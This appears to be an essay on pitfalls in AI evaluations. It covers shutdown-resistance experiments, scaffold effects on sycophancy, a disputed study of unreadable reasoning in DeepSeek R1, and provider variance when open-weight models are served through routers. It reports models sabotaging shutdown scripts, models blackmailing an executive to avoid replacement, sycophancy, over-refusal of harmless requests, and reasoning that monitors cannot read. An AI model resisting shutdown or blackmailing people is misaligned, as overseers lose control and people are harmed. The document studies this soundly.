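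By Miller's formula, adding new requests reduces the standard error of a test's overall average more than repeating the same ones. In the example with 100 requests and a 2% average, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with one reply per request and 0.6 with ten. Collecting the same 1,000 replies from 1,000 different requests of the same mix would reduce it to 0.4. But with only one reply per request, the evaluator couldn't calculate an any-of-ten rate.

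Repeating the same requests also gives weak evidence about requests outside the test. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran the tests on successful coding patches under changed conditions and found none that lost its passing verdict. With no events in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Treating each patch exposed to the changed conditions as independent gave a limit of 4.95%. But the patches came from only 25 tasks, and treating the tasks as the independent units gave a limit of 11.29% on the share of tasks affected. Even finding no lost verdicts across all 91 available tasks would have left a limit of 3.24%, above the researchers' 3% threshold.

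## Shutdown and sycophancy tests under different instructions and scaffolds

Repeating a test makes its result more precise, but only for the instructions used. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran each condition 1,000 times to test whether models would accept a shutdown, and rewording one instruction could still change how often they did by tens of percentage points.

In the task from Palisade's first report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), the model works at the command line of an isolated test computer and solves simple maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, a message warns that requesting the next problem will trigger a script that shuts down the machine. The model can request the problem anyway and leave its task unfinished, or disable the script and carry on.

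In Palisade's first experiments, the prompt didn't tell the models how to treat a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, while Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never did. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro now complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still disabled the script in some runs.

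In a later paper, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs without an instruction to allow shutdown. Adding this instruction to the user prompt cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt said that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

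The models that Palisade tested also disabled the script more often when the shutdown instruction was moved to the system prompt. Palisade doesn't know why. The move should have reduced resistance, because OpenAI trains its models to rank the developer's instructions, which go in the system prompt, above the user's. But it changes both the instruction's authority and its place in the text, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

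### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Palisade's prompts told the models to solve all the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, argued that models resisted because the prompt didn't make clear which order came first. The two researchers, from Google DeepMind, built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

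| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next task, while Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model succeeded in interfering with the shutdown. A model that saves its answers and then accepts the shutdown is therefore neither compliant under the first definition nor resistant under the second. So Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the script in the other 93% of runs.

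The third condition's prompt also changed two things at once, giving shutdown priority and telling the model to keep requesting tasks. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from the instruction to keep requesting tasks rather than from the priority given to shutdown.

With the same prompts, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication with Palisade's code, got a similar result. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 runs. Zero cases in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and zero in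 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%.

Palisade largely agrees about the cause. In the comments under its first report, one of the researchers wrote that a survival drive was only one hypothesis and mostly not a good explanation. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* (2025) instead suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks. But Palisade doesn't accept that clear instructions solve the problem, since Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs under Palisade's strongest wording. In a 2026 follow-up with a model controlling a robot, Palisade Research again found that explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

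Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the ones they had written themselves. Two prompts that look unambiguous to a person can therefore produce different rates of shutdown resistance, so an evaluator can't establish that an instruction is clear just by reading it.

Thorstad argues that the experiments provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, partly because they use a single harmless task and partly because the problem lies largely with Grok 4. The first point is fair, but the second understates the results for other models. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in 23.4% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Codex-mini, also from OpenAI, resisted in 47%, even though it was instructed to allow the shutdown with the task unfinished.

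### What the wording can reveal about motive

The prompt variations rule out a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini in this environment, but not a weaker one. A model with a weak preference for survival and a stronger one for following instructions will comply whenever the instructions are clear, and so will a model with no preference for survival. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this and conclude that the environment is too noisy to measure a weak preference.

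The threat of replacement is weaker evidence because Gemini often responded as if the whole setup were a puzzle and the threat weren't real. Among runs in which it didn't comply at once, 33% of those without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

Palisade's results seem to point the other way. When its prompt warned the model that "you will never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model tested. That could reflect a preference for survival, but the models could also be imitating stories about AI or taking the dramatic warning as a hint about how they are expected to behave. One commenter rewrote the task as a game in which the model earned points for shutting down after a shutdown warning. Adding a similar "never run again" line to that prompt didn't noticeably raise resistance,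 which fits a drive to complete the task better than a drive to survive. But the commenter had tuned the prompt on two of the models, so their results are weaker evidence.

A better test would combine two of DeepMind's conditions by letting the model finish its task and then telling it that a newer model will replace it. Resistance at that point couldn't be an attempt to finish the maths. DeepMind's control had a finished task but no threat of replacement.

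Even if researchers agreed on the motive, they could still disagree about how worrying the behavior is. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that blocking a shutdown to finish a task is what theorists had predicted, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. Developers can't write an exception into the prompt for every such case. A co-author of the post replied that a model whose goals come from its instructions is much easier to control than one with goals of its own, because a developer can tell it that some constraints always come first. That control depends on whether a general instruction works in situations nobody foresaw, but the shutdown experiments mostly tested instructions that mentioned shutdown by name.

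Another commenter brought up Anthropic's blackmail experiments, in which most models threatened an executive who planned to replace them, even when they had no conflicting goal. Ambiguity between two tasks can't explain that result. But Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behavior came from self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the setup.

### One scaffold with opposite effects

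Scaffolds change a model's instructions too, often in ways that the evaluator never sees. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models in four configurations and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. In the simplest configuration, the model answered in a single call. The other three used scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools
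- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls called workers answer them, and a final call combines the answers

The four benchmarks had 2,617 questions in total, which gave 62,808 records, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. One benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each question comes from a user who describes themselves and their opinions, and the model has to choose an answer. The table shows how often models chose an answer that didn't simply agree with the user:

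| Model | Single call | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The map-reduce scaffold made Opus considerably more sycophantic and Llama considerably less, but someone who saw only the last row would conclude that it had no effect.

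The sub-questions may explain part of this. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama for 25.8%. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer on 18.7% of the items where it mentioned these details and 46.0% of the rest. For Llama, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. This correlation may not be causal, because the items that prompt a model to repeat a user's politics may also be the ones that invite agreement. Removing those details from the sub-questions and rerunning the same items would test the explanation.

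The table omits the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the sycophancy questions in its place. Gringras's first account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), included those answers under "Gemini", with a non-sycophantic rate of 6.0%. Including them lowered the average non-sycophantic rate for single calls from 33.8% to 29.2%.

### Lost answer options

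Map-reduce lowered the average share of safe answers across all four benchmarks from 75.9% to 68.6%, while the other two scaffolds each lowered it by less than one percentage point. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores there fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

To find the cause, Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them, the original question marked its answer options with labels such as "(A)". These labels never reached the first worker, and they reached the second in only three runs and the third in five. Most workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice from a list they had not seen.

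Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on five models. The share of the loss that this reversed is

recovery = (score with options restored − map-reduce score) / (single-call score − map-reduce score)

Opus gave 189 safe answers with a single call, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it recovered 29 of the 32 it had lost, or 91%. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama none. Together, the five models recovered about 60%. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction. None of the 200 questions were about sycophancy, so lost options may be unrelated to the opposite shifts in Opus and Llama.

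A small comparison on 50 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, supports this explanation. DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, but only 4 with a LangChain version that also gave its workers the original question. "Map-reduce lowers safety" is therefore too broad a conclusion, although anyone who deploys a scaffold that drops part of the question will still get the lower performance.

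Gringras made the same mistake when testing commercial frameworks. The code left out BBQ's answer options, so no model chose "unknown", the unbiased answer when a passage doesn't contain enough information. This looked like a large rise in bias until Gringras read the prompts. In another test, the answer parser mistook the word "I" at the start of a reply for option I. Fixing the parser cut the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15.

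A higher score didn't always mean safer behavior either. Map-reduce raised the average score on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points, but 375 of the benchmark's 500 requests are harmless, so a scaffold can gain points by making models refuse less. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama refused 83.2% of harmful requests, down from 94.4%.

### Multiple-choice and open answers

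The lost options led Gringras to test answer format directly. Five models answered the same 220 questions with and without a list of options. The two controls, a quiz about AI and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, don't measure safety:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
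| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI facts (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The answer format changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple-choice questions, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when answers were open-ended.

Gringras's first account of the study gave BBQ figures of 83.0% for multiple choice and 99.2% for open answers, a gap of 16.2 points. The October 2026 version of the paper raises the multiple-choice figure to 94.3% without giving a reason, which removes most of the gap. People who still quote the 16.2-point gap are probably overstating the effect of format on this benchmark.

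The remaining gaps could also come from the grading. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras first argued that a lenient judge would have raised the control scores too, but in the later version no longer claims that the controls rule out this explanation. The judge followed different instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient about bias and strict about general knowledge.

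The controls are also weak. The quiz about AI had only ten questions, so its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points. Some MMLU questions referred to options that the open version didn't show, and removing three such questions shrank the gap on single calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points. A better check on the judge would be to have people grade a sample of the open answers without knowing which model wrote them.

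Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, so small choices about prompts or parsing could have favoured it. Leaving Opus out reduced the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on including Opus. But Opus's high scores need confirmation from software built with another model.

A configuration error also limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 with scaffolds. On the refusal benchmark, 42% of the Gemini replies with usable logs ended in a call of at least 1,000 tokens, so truncation may have affected many of them. The scaffolds were basic, without web search or other outside tools, and the study didn't test dangerous capabilities or deception.

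### Which system prompt to use

Both cases leave evaluators with a practical choice. They can test a model with no system prompt, with the one that a product uses or with one written to bring out the worst behavior. Each supports a different claim:

| System prompt | What the result describes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The model when its operator gives no guidance | Templates or client software may add text anyway |
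| The deployed one | One product as its customers use it | It may no longer apply once the operator edits the prompt |
| Adversarial | What someone who controls the prompt can make the model do | A failed attack may only mean that the search was too short |

The third test matters most when an attacker can write the system prompt. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and so can many API customers. In a consumer chatbot, the company writes the system prompt, so a realistic attack has to come through the user's messages while that prompt stays in place.

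DeepMind's clarified shutdown prompts, the reverse of an adversarial test, show that an operator who knows about the problem can prevent it in this environment, but not that operators do so. A developer who quoted the 100% compliance as a fact about Gemini would be overlooking the 84% under a simpler instruction.

Protective instructions can also make models perform worse. Gringras ran scaffolds with the same four calls but different review instructions. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered all six models' accuracy on BBQ, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Models began answering "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, by up to 18.7 points (Llama). An operator who adds a safety instruction therefore has to test its effect on other behavior.

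An evaluator testing an agent has to check which prompt reaches each call. In Gringras's study, the benchmark's instructions served as the system prompt, but the scaffold replaced them entirely in calls that split up questions or criticised answers. A restrictive benchmark prompt can also stop a scaffold from working properly, as happened in all ten GPT-5.2 cases in a trial of a different scaffold.

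A model sold through an API has no single deployed prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth's eight families of prompts shifted refusals of harmful requests by about seven points. A developer would therefore need to test a sample of realistic prompts and report the range. For a single product, running the same questions with and without the deployed prompt shows how much of the product's safety depends on that prompt and could be lost if a customer uses the same model without it.

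## The study of unreadable reasoning in DeepSeek R1

Evaluators who fix the prompt, the temperature and the token limits can still get a misleading result if the provider runs the model badly. This probably happened in Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which reported that DeepSeek R1, an open-weights reasoning model, often reasons in text that people can't read. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), a replication by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, found almost no unreadable text after switching to another provider.

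Jose's finding mattered because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to notice that it plans to cheat or sabotage a task before it acts. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't directly encourage readable reasoning. If this training turned reasoning into gibberish by default, a monitor would have little to check. Researchers had already seen OpenAI's o3 fill its reasoning with odd words such as "illusions", "overshadow" and "vantage", and Jose's paper suggested that the problem wasn't limited to o3.

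### Two explanations for the gibberish

Jose gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, leaving out the answer options to make them harder. R1 answered each question three times through OpenRouter. GPT-4o then graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less readable text. The average score was 4.30, and 29.4% of replies scored 7 or more. One reply included the words "Thereforexxx after lengthy reasoning, the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot".

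This didn't look like normal R1 output to nostalgebraist, who had used the model a lot and found its reasoning fluent even on long, hard problems. But badly configured endpoints sometimes made R1 produce "token soup", an almost random-looking jumble of words and fragments. The jumble also appeared in final answers, so it didn't seem to be specific to reasoning.

Jose replied that, as far as he remembered, the providers that returned readable reasoning were the ones marked as serving a quantized R1. If he was right, the gibberish came from the original, unquantized model. Both explanations fit the variation between providers, so readability alone couldn't show which endpoints were faulty.

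Jose's published files weaken the argument about quantization. The configuration listed two providers, Nebius and an endpoint labelled "targon/fp8", and every request in the logs went to Targon. Fp8 means 8-bit precision, so the gibberish apparently came from an endpoint marked as quantized too. DeepSeek released R1's weights in fp8, so the label doesn't imply any loss of precision for this model.

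### The same code with another provider

By April 2026 neither Targon nor Nebius offered R1 through OpenRouter. The only remaining providers were Novita and Microsoft's Azure, and nostalgebraist first let the router use both. Azure's replies often had no final answer, apparently because R1 had run out of room while still reasoning. This had happened occasionally in Jose's run, but it was much more common with Azure. So nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Novita alone, which apparently also served R1 at fp8:

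| Measure | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Replies scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Replies scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon column comes from Jose's files. In those files, 20.3% of replies score 7 or more, compared with 29.4% in the paper, and nostalgebraist couldn't find the reason for the difference. Both figures are far above Novita's 0%.

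No Novita reply scored above 5, and only three scored 5. GPT-4o criticized those three for repetition, unclear phrasing and complicated chemical names. A change in GPT-4o between the two runs could have shifted the scores a little, but nostalgebraist also looked through the Novita transcripts and found none that were meaningfully illegible.

Dropping Azure after seeing its results gave nostalgebraist some freedom to pick a favourable provider, but Azure's blank answers were a good reason to drop it. One readable endpoint is enough to show that R1 doesn't have to reason in gibberish on these questions, but not how most endpoints behaved in 2025.

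### From accuracy to a faulty endpoint

To decide which endpoint was at fault, nostalgebraist compared how accurately each answered the questions. A fault in serving a model can easily make it worse at graduate-level science but is very unlikely to make it better. If Novita's R1 was both more readable and more accurate, Targon's was probably the damaged one. This reasoning would fail if Novita had secretly been running a stronger model, which nostalgebraist considered far-fetched.

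With about 300 replies from each provider, the 3.9-percentage-point rise in correct answers is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The 11.5-point fall in wrong answers is about three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be.

The difference was largest on the questions where Jose's Targon replies were least legible. On questions where those replies had an average illegibility score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Novita's error rate was only 28.8% overall, so these questions were harder for it too. Difficulty therefore explains part of the link between illegibility and errors in Jose's data, but it can't explain why Novita's answers to the same questions were so much more accurate.

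The 30-point gap is probably an overestimate, because nostalgebraist used Targon's replies to choose the questions. Some questions would have qualified because Targon happened to do badly in that run, and a second Targon run would probably have done better on them too. Jose's files include another, similar run of the experiment, which might be used to measure this effect. The comparison across all 100 questions doesn't have this problem.

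The replication lacks a trusted reference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own API, so nostalgebraist couldn't compare either provider with an official endpoint. Someone could still run the weights on their own hardware, but that takes a server with roughly 700 GB of graphics memory.

Nobody has established what went wrong at Targon either. The weights may have been intact and the sampling at fault. Jose recalled that a low temperature reduced the unreadable reasoning. Targon may also have failed to trim unlikely tokens, as the institutes in the joint exercise suspected with Model E. Either way, the high illegibility scores would be a configuration artifact.

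### Jose's concession and what remains in dispute

Jose called the replication "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He wrote that he should have run capability tests on several providers to find out which one served R1 properly, instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. Others had also told him that the grader gave bad scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

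Jose still defends some of the paper. He thinks its results for Qwen models may depend less on the provider, though he isn't confident of this. He also thinks its evidence that models make some use of unreadable reasoning is still interesting. He and nostalgebraist at first seemed to disagree about whether such reasoning helps. According to the replication note, the gibberish "was not helping the model reach the right answer". Jose objected that unreadable reasoning could help a model while still being worse than readable reasoning, and that it would be worrying if the model could use text that a monitor couldn't follow.

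Nostalgebraist replied that the note meant only that R1 would have done better with readable reasoning. Whether gibberish is better than no further reasoning is a separate question. To test it, a researcher could stop the model where its text becomes unreadable, make it answer at once, and compare the results with those it gets when allowed to continue. Nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish added almost nothing but didn't run this test.

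In the paper, Jose also collected 100 replies to each of 100 questions. Overall, he found very little correlation between readability and correctness, although on many individual questions, more readable replies were noticeably more or less likely to be correct. This is evidence against a large general benefit from unreadable text, but it doesn't rule out a benefit on particular questions. Any replies from a faulty endpoint would show only how a damaged model reasons.

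Other researchers have had trouble measuring the behavior. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes difficulties in reproducing it in open models and the limits of using language models as graders. The same researcher wrote in a comment on Jose's work that different graders gave inconsistent scores and might be penalising Chinese words that made sense in context. The researcher also had QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answer from complete chains of thought it was given. Less readable chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for chain length.

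After the replication, the R1 results no longer support the claim that training makes reasoning unreadable, but some other evidence still does. OpenAI's own researchers have published strange reasoning from o3, which a third-party provider can't have caused. DeepSeek also reported that the reasoning of R1-Zero, an earlier model trained without a first stage of worked examples, was hard to read and mixed languages. Researchers still disagree about how readable reasoning would be if developers did nothing to keep it readable.

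### How a router chooses

Jose had at least named the providers he wanted. Researchers who name none leave the choice to the router, and many don't realise how much this can matter. In July 2026 an AI safety research fellow warned about this on the forum LessWrong, using Jose's paper as the main example. About half of the safety researchers the fellow had talked to didn't know about the problem.

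OpenRouter used to favour cheap providers. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, it set aside any with recent outages and chose at random among the cheapest of the rest, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. If pᵢ is the price of provider i, its chance of getting a request was

P(i) = (1/pᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/pⱼ²)

If three stable providers charged $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, the cheapest would get 73% of requests, the next 18% and the most expensive 8%.

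OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes the current default, which is also a weighted random choice, but the weights now depend on speed, rate limits and reliability as well as price. The router measures these from recent traffic, and a provider's share of requests can change within minutes. Its only measure of quality is whether a provider's tool calls are well formed. In a test without tools, an endpoint that returned gibberish quickly and cheaply could therefore keep its share.

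OpenRouter applies an extra check to requests with tools. Its *Auto Exacto* explains that the company regularly runs GPQA Diamond and a test of airline customer service on each provider's endpoints, then moves poor performers down the list. Evaluators can look up these scores, which might have exposed an endpoint like Targon's. But an endpoint counts as a poor performer only if it scores more than two standard deviations below the median for its model, so the check would miss a fault that most providers shared.

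An evaluator can also change the provider by accident. If a request sets a response limit, OpenRouter sends the request only to providers that support replies of that length. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens could therefore exclude some providers, and a comparison meant to measure truncation would then also reflect differences between providers.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

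It might seem that random routing only adds noise, which would average out over enough requests. It would if both sides of a comparison had the same mix of providers. But if endpoint j handles a share wⱼ of a run and has a score of Sⱼ, the expected result is

score = Σⱼ wⱼ · Sⱼ

and the shares can differ between runs. The July post gives an example from logged runs of QwQ. With the same configuration, Nebius handled 90% of requests in one run and DeepInfra 10%, while in another run Nebius handled 15% and DeepInfra 85%.

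Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests through the first provider and 50% through the second. The first mix would give a refusal rate of 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%, and the second 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 50% = 53%. With 10,000 requests per run, each result would have a margin of error of about one point, so the 15-point difference would be highly statistically significant. A researcher who had changed the system prompt between the runs would attribute the difference to the prompt.

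Alternating the two prompts within one run would make the comparison fair by giving them roughly the same mix of providers. The refusal rate would still combine results from different endpoints, and researchers could determine the mix only by logging which provider answered each request.

### Price and precision labels

More expensive endpoints don't reliably serve a model closer to the one its developer released. Meta released Llama-3.3 70B in 16-bit precision, but the July post found that the most expensive endpoint ran it at 8 bits, a cheaper one at 16 bits, and the cheapest at 8 bits.

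Filtering by precision excludes heavily compressed copies, but two endpoints with the same precision label can still behave very differently, as Targon and Novita apparently did. A lower-precision copy can also do well. In OpenRouter's announcement *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) reports that the one provider running DeepSeek 3.1 at 4 bits was "quite competitive" with the others on a benchmark.

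Clark attributes most differences to the difficulty of running models at scale and doesn't believe any provider has deliberately lowered quality. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. Providers tend to improve in the weeks after a model's release, and Clark names R1 as an example. Early problems can't fully explain Jose's results, though, because he ran the experiment in October 2025, about nine months after R1 came out.

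Clark also found that how often and how accurately models called tools varied much more between providers than standard benchmarks suggested. A good benchmark score is therefore useful evidence that an endpoint isn't badly broken, but weaker evidence that it refuses the same requests as the original.

### The dispute over the July post

A weaker part of the July post was its review of AI safety codebases that used OpenRouter. The author had asked Claude to do the review, and the first version of the post presented Claude's count of codebases using OpenRouter "unsafely" as a main finding. One commenter agreed with the post's advice but called the post "slop research". The review had counted MathArena, a maths benchmark, as safety research, and the author had only spot-checked the totals.

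In a second audit, Claude graded ten providers on what they disclosed. It marked Anthropic down for giving no written guarantee that the weights behind a dated model name stay fixed, although the company's documentation says it doesn't update them. The commenter also pointed out that people mostly use OpenRouter for open-weight models, which makes a grade for Anthropic less relevant.

The author then moved the count to a footnote that attributes it to Claude, acknowledged the error about Anthropic, and checked every claim in the main text by hand. An OpenRouter employee prompted further corrections. The commenter withdrew a downvote and called the revised post much better.

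Even an accurate count would show only how many projects were exposed to the problem. The author acknowledges that finding out whether routing changed a particular result takes detailed knowledge of the experiment, and usually a rerun. Some projects may also want a mix of providers because they are studying what OpenRouter's customers receive. The arguments about sampling, price and precision don't depend on the count.

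### Pinning a provider

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by pinning, which means requiring the router to use one provider. On OpenRouter this takes a few settings:

- `order` names the provider. A plain name such as "deepinfra" can match several endpoints, so the evaluator needs the full name, such as "deepinfra/fp8".
- `allow_fallbacks` has to be false, or the router will try other public providers when the chosen one fails.
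- `require_parameters` has to be true, or a provider that doesn't support a setting such as top-k may still get the request and ignore the setting.

A run pinned to one provider stops when that provider goes down. This is inconvenient for a product, but for an experiment it is usually better than silently switching endpoints. It is still worth recording the provider of every reply in a pinned run. nostalgebraist could identify Targon only because Jose's logs recorded providers, which an earlier run in the same files did not.

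Pinning can't stop a provider from changing its own software or settings, and customers may have no way to find out. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None disclosed enough for an outsider to connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers were using.

Closed models can also vary by route, and commenters on the July post found differences for Claude. *The Name Is Not the Model* compared two routes to Gemini 3.1 Pro by sending both the same harmful requests at the same time. A panel of 11 graders judged that the model complied with 12% of the requests through Google and 57% through OpenRouter's free tier. Requesting a dated version from OpenRouter didn't produce stable results. Over twelve days, that version's compliance rate was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and finally 19%.

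## gpt-oss and Kimi K2 served by different companies

Testers compared many endpoints at once for two other open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Engineers traced some of the differences to particular faults, which nobody has done for Targon's R1.

### gpt-oss-120b on a maths competition

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it through eleven providers on AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 problems. Each provider got 32 runs with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, gives the median scores from the first results and from an update on 20 August:

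| Provider | First results | 20 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, so Azure's endpoint typically solved four fewer problems than the best ones, and CompactifAI's solved 17 fewer.

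A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used serving engine (the software that loads the weights and generates text). This version ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. Anyone comparing medium with high effort on Azure that week would have found no difference and might have concluded that effort doesn't matter for this model. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

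CompactifAI sells compressed models, which its press release said "retain original accuracy". Groq's score also recovered, but Willison doesn't explain why, or why Amazon's score was low. Epoch AI separately found that only Amazon's endpoint didn't get the correct effort setting from OpenRouter. That would lower a score in the same way, but it could explain Artificial Analysis's result only if Artificial Analysis also sent its requests through OpenRouter.

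### Kimi K2 and its tool calls

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops Kimi K2, heard from users that the model handled tool calls badly on some endpoints. A tool call is a structured message the model outputs to make the scaffold run a search, a command or some other program. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the replies with those from the company's own API.

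It takes two measurements. The first is whether the model decides to call a tool on the same requests. If M is the number of requests on which Moonshot's endpoint makes a call, V the number on which the provider's does, and B the number on which both do, the similarity is

F1 = 2B / (M + V)

The second is the share of the provider's tool calls that are valid, meaning that they fit the format specified in the request. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025, for two versions of the model:

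| Endpoint | Model | Tool calls | Similarity (F1) | Valid calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | K2 0905 | 1,274 | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | K2 0905 | 1,453 | At least 80% | 100% |
| Groq | K2 0905 | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Together | K2 0905 | 1,266 | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Nebius | K2 0905 | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| Moonshot | K2 Thinking | 1,958 | Reference | 100% |
| Chutes | K2 Thinking | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.0% |

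Results from Moonshot's own API also vary between runs. Repeated runs of K2 0905 had an average similarity of 84%, so Moonshot accepts any similarity above 80%. For K2 Thinking, the average was 76% and the threshold is 73%.

Groq's tool calls were all valid, but it often made them on different requests than Moonshot did. Together matched Moonshot more closely on when to make a call, but some of its calls were invalid. A provider can therefore pass either check and fail the other.

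The Chutes result matters most for safety tests. The formula implies that the Chutes endpoint made a tool call on about 1,910 of the 1,958 requests where Moonshot's did, and on about 1,750 where Moonshot's did not. The same model therefore used a tool on 91% of requests through Chutes and 49% through Moonshot. A test of whether an agent acts when it should hold back would have given a much worse result through Chutes. Nebius's endpoint made about half as many calls as Moonshot's, so the same test might have made the model look unusually restrained.

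### Faults in templates and parsers

The best-documented repair is in the engine that many providers use. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a contributor ran K2 on standard vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. There were three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting that the chat template needed, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the model's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text.
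- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
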